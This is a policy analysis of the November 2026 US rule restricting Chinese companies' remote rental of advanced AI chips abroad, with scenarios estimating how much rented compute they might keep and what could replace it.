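The estimate of about 1 million rented H100e is for early 2026, when Chinese companies could rent chips abroad almost freely. A US rule changed that on 19 November 2026, so a forecast for 2027 has to account for chips that are never delivered and leases that end early.

### Why renting was legal

US export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network fell outside those controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

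Renting was therefore generally legal, but there were exceptions:

- Exporters need a licence to supply hardware to a company on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. A lease could break this rule if it amounted to ordering chips for a listed company. BIS extended the restriction to affiliates of listed companies in 2025, but BIS (2025) then suspended the extension until 9 November 2026, with the option of a longer suspension.
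- False statements to export authorities are an offence even if the rental itself is legal. An operator can't claim that its chips are for local customers when it has promised them to someone else.
- Exporters need a licence if they know that their hardware will support certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips to third countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the administration's last week, would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with stricter terms for some than others. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

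The Remote Access Security Act takes a more direct approach and would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access itself. AsiaOne reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and that it was awaiting Senate action on 12 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

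### How the rules tightened in 2026

The first step of the year came on 31 May, when BIS (2026) stated that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. This changed less than it seemed to, because the requirement dated from 2023, according to a BIS spokesperson quoted in Quartz (2026). Some exporters had apparently assumed it had lapsed along with the diffusion rule, and Greenberg Traurig (2026), a law firm, warned them not to rely on a buyer's location alone.

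The guidance covered purchases, so Chinese companies could still rent from foreign owners. It also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS neither defined that term nor said how long the permission would last. An estimate would therefore still count the chips that Chinese companies already owned abroad, but assume limited growth in that number after the guidance.

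US pressure on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The Information reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips* that a BIS spokesperson had confirmed a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips. An official described talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List as preliminary. By late August, a small group in the administration was drafting a rule on remote access, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

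In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the missing chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) says the affair heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. The affair may have hastened the new rule, but the administration had been working on one for months.

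Chinese companies expected a crackdown, and traders in China began stockpiling restricted chips. AsiaOne's sources said one major cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity abroad and other companies had contacted data centre operators. None of the sources described a signed lease, so there is no basis yet for adding any of this capacity to the 1 million.

### What the November rule covers

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) created two licence requirements, one based on a data centre's customers and the other on its location:

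- **Customers:** Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Access through a reseller counts too.
- **Location:** Exporters need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

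Both requirements apply to the data-centre chips that BIS already restricts, such as the A100, H100, H200 and Blackwell generation, and to servers containing them. The customer requirement doesn't distinguish between training and running models. Its one exemption by use is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The following cases show how the two requirements work together:

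| Case | Does the supplier or operator need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports B200s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the location |
| An American cloud company sends B200s to its own Malaysian site for American customers | No, but the exporter must report it |
| The same company sends thousands of B200s there for ByteDance's language models | Yes, because of the customer |
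| A Japanese provider imports 15,000 B200s for Tencent's language models | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Japanese provider rents 100 H100s to a Chinese start-up and has no other Chinese customers | No, because the amount is too small |
| A Japanese provider rents chips to ByteDance only for TikTok's recommendations | No, because of the exemption |

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a "significant" amount as 12 million points of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked to work as a unit. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than DeepSeek-V3 needed and about a tenth of Kimi K3's pre-training. Without a licence, Chinese companies can still rent enough compute for experiments and small models. Replacing all of their rented compute in amounts below the threshold would take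 about 1,300 separate data centres.

A data centre's location doesn't by itself exempt a lease from the export rules. In July, BIS (2026) gave the government and approved companies of the United Arab Emirates licence-free access to advanced chips, which could attract some of the construction that would have gone to Malaysia. But a data centre in the Emirates that serves Chinese companies above the threshold still falls under the customer requirement.

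#### Existing leases

Existing leases didn't end on 19 November. An operator that was already providing significant compute to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case. An operator without a licence by then will "face future export restrictions", which threatens its supply of new chips but doesn't clearly make continued service illegal. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

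An operator that imported its chips years ago for other customers also needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change the threshold or other details.

#### Nvidia's pause

Nvidia seems to have gone further than the rule required. A senior industry insider told Yicai on 28 November that Nvidia had notified partners, including Dell and Supermicro, of a temporary halt to server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The halt doesn't extend to Brazil and has no stated end date, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). This account comes from one anonymous source, but Faisal also reports that Nvidia halted some sales to Malaysia and three of its neighbours. The pause reduces the supply of new chips but leaves installed ones running.

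### Separating installed chips from new supply

Export rules usually stop new chips before they affect installed ones, so a forecast should treat the two separately:

rented compute in a year ≈ compute rented now × share still accessible + new rented compute

In March, Aolani, which has a Malaysian data centre for ByteDance, had perhaps 3,000 H100s and planned to add 36,000 B200s. Any B200s that arrived before 19 November count as installed, and ByteDance can keep using them unless Aolani stops the service. Those that hadn't arrived by then now need a licence because of both the customer and the location, so a forecast should count few of them.

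Because Oracle is American, the location requirement doesn't apply to the cluster it reportedly provides to ByteDance in Southeast Asia. The customer requirement does apply, both to adding new chips and to continuing to provide the existing ones after February. That cluster may account for more than half of all the compute Chinese companies rent, so BIS's decision about Oracle could change the national estimate more than all its other decisions combined.

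### Three scenarios

The scenarios below start from 1 million rented H100e and the roughly 2.9 million that China probably had at home by the end of 2026. All the numbers are illustrative. Chinese companies probably rent more than 1 million by now, since that figure is from early in the year, but the results for rented compute scale in proportion to the number rented.

For comparison, the table includes a case where the US never changed the rules and rented compute doubled in a year. The stock inside China stays constant so that the effect of losing access is easier to see. The last column assumes that companies use 70% of their rented chips and 10% of their domestic ones for training, as in the earlier single-company example.

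| Scenario | Rented after a year (H100e) | Average rented during the year (H100e) | All compute used after a year (H100e) | Used for training after a year (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule, rentals double | 2.0 million | 1.5 million | 4.9 million | 1.7 million |
| Leases continue, growth stops | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 3.9 million | 1.0 million |
| Access ends evenly over the year | 0 | 0.5 million | 2.9 million | 0.3 million |
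| Access ends at once | 0 | 0 | 2.9 million | 0.3 million |

Stopping growth leaves Chinese companies, after a year, with 1 million fewer H100e than they would have had without the rule. An analyst who checked only whether existing leases had survived would miss that loss.

A gradual end and a sudden one leave the same amount of compute after a year, but a gradual end gives companies the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for that year. Using 70% of that for training would cover about 35 development programmes the size of K3's. Companies could also schedule their largest runs first and finish those already in progress, which a sudden end would interrupt.

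The November rule is closest to the second and third rows. If BIS grants most licences, or operators keep leasing without them, leases will continue without growth. If BIS refuses most licences, access will probably decline as operators give up Chinese customers to protect their future supply of Nvidia chips. A sudden end would require a further step, such as an order to cut off named companies. Reasonable weights might be 50% for continued leases, 40% for a gradual end and 10% for a sudden one, which gives an expected 500,000 H100e after a year.

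That average is useful for adding up a national total, but it matches none of the three scenarios. It is better to report the scenarios too and change their weights as evidence arrives. Licence decisions around 17 February would be the most informative evidence. Resumed shipments to Malaysia would make growth more likely, but only if the chips were for data centres that can serve Chinese customers.

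#### What could replace the lost compute

Only additional chips count as replacement. Huawei planned to make large numbers of Ascends in 2027 before the rule existed, so those chips belong in every scenario. If Chinese companies lose all their rented compute, these are plausible changes in other supplies over the following year:

| Source | Low case (H100e) | High case (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| H200 imports | 0 | 300,000 |
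| Extra domestic chips | 0 | 100,000 |
| Change in smuggling | −50,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | −50,000 | 600,000 |

The high case for H200s assumes that Nvidia reverses its November decision to stop shipping to China and sells at roughly its third-quarter pace. Beijing would also have to approve the imports. Extra domestic production is small because China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits what Huawei can make, regardless of demand. Meituan seems to have got 60% of rated performance from its chips. At that rate, 100,000 H100e of domestic hardware would do the training work of 60,000 H100e.

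Smuggling could increase or decrease. Higher prices in China would attract more smugglers, and operators that lose their Chinese customers might sell them the hardware. If a tenth of the 1 million rented H100e ended up in China this way, that alone would add 100,000. But some smuggled servers have passed through Malaysia, and Nvidia is now sending fewer servers there, which could reduce smuggling.

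Even the high case replaces only 60% of the lost compute by the end of the year, and half of that depends on Nvidia and two governments changing their policies. Chinese companies could respond faster by moving domestic chips from serving users to training, but this would slow their service.

### The arguments over restricting access

Supporters of the restrictions argue that it makes little sense to bar a Chinese company from using a chip in Beijing but let it use the same chip in Johor. Republican congressman Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told the House that cloud access gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). BIS adds that models trained this way could help with weapons development and cyberattacks. Opponents can reply that a rented chip stays under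 someone else's control. That control matters for serving users, which requires continuous access, but much less for training, because the developer keeps the finished model after the lease ends.

Restrictions should also slow Chinese developers, as Tencent's president told investors. But K3's pre-training would have occupied only about 1% of China's rented compute for two months, so developers could still train models of that size after a partial cut. The cut would do more to limit how many developers can train such models, how many experiments they can run, and whether any of them can attempt a 10^26 FLOP training run. The freed chips would also go to someone else. If American users took 1 million H100e that China now rents, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from 5.3 to 8.9, based on the early-2026 figures.

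One argument for keeping access open is that it gives Washington information and leverage. Cloud companies can record who uses their chips and switch the chips off in a crisis, but they can't do either with a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia. So far, however, the information has been poor. In August a US agency was still mapping the rentals, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure for the computing involved when it announced the rule. The leverage is also less useful if Chinese developers have already trained their models by the time Washington uses it.

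Another argument is that a ban would help Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise use Nvidia. Yicai's insider expects Chinese companies to build data centres with domestic servers next year, even if progress is slower and returns are lower, which would speed up the industry's development. The counterargument is that Beijing was already pushing companies towards domestic chips, and that more orders can't quickly fix the memory shortage. A ban is therefore more likely to help Huawei over five years than over one.

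The harm to other countries is easier to see. Lenders have delayed lending to one company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients, according to Yicai Global. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforces the rule. Data centre operators may find other customers, but a chip industry insider doubted that Southeast Asia could use so much capacity without China.

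The most persuasive argument for access is the one about information, but it supports licensed rentals with mandatory reporting more than a return to the old rules. The case for restricting access is strongest for clusters large enough to train a frontier model, and the November threshold is far below that size.

### What reporting duties could reveal

The new rule requires data centres and exporters to check who their customers are, including whether they have indirect Chinese owners. Earlier rules had begun to create similar records. Licences for H200 exports to China require customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users.

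These records could answer questions that journalists can't, such as how many chips ByteDance rents from Oracle. But companies give them to BIS, which doesn't have to publish them. The public would learn most from a quarterly total of licensed compute for each host country, which BIS could publish without naming customers. Even one such total could considerably narrow ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. Investigations may also make some records public. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for documents about the chip-diversion investigation involving Nvidia.

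Customer records show who uses a chip, but an operator could falsify its location. Tang reports on Senate proposals that include having the Commerce Department track AI chips. One way to track a chip is for a server in a known place to send it a request that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so even at the speed of light a signal needs 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location because the network might be congested.

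Regular checks of this kind would show which of Megaspeed's missing chips were still in Southeast Asia, but not whether a Chinese company was using them. A good estimate of both where the compute is and who uses it therefore also needs customer records.

A strict ban could make rentals harder to count. Companies would have reasons to rent through intermediaries, split leases among unlinked sites below the threshold, or describe language-model training as work on a recommender system. Operators would stop publicizing their Chinese customers, and people who now talk to reporters about legal deals would risk exposing illegal ones.

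Fewer reported deals would therefore be weak evidence that Chinese companies were renting less. In early 2026, reporters had perhaps found two-thirds of the rented compute. Suppose that a year from now they can identify 250,000 H100e. If they still find two-thirds, the true total is 375,000, but if secrecy has cut the fraction they find to one-third, it is 750,000.
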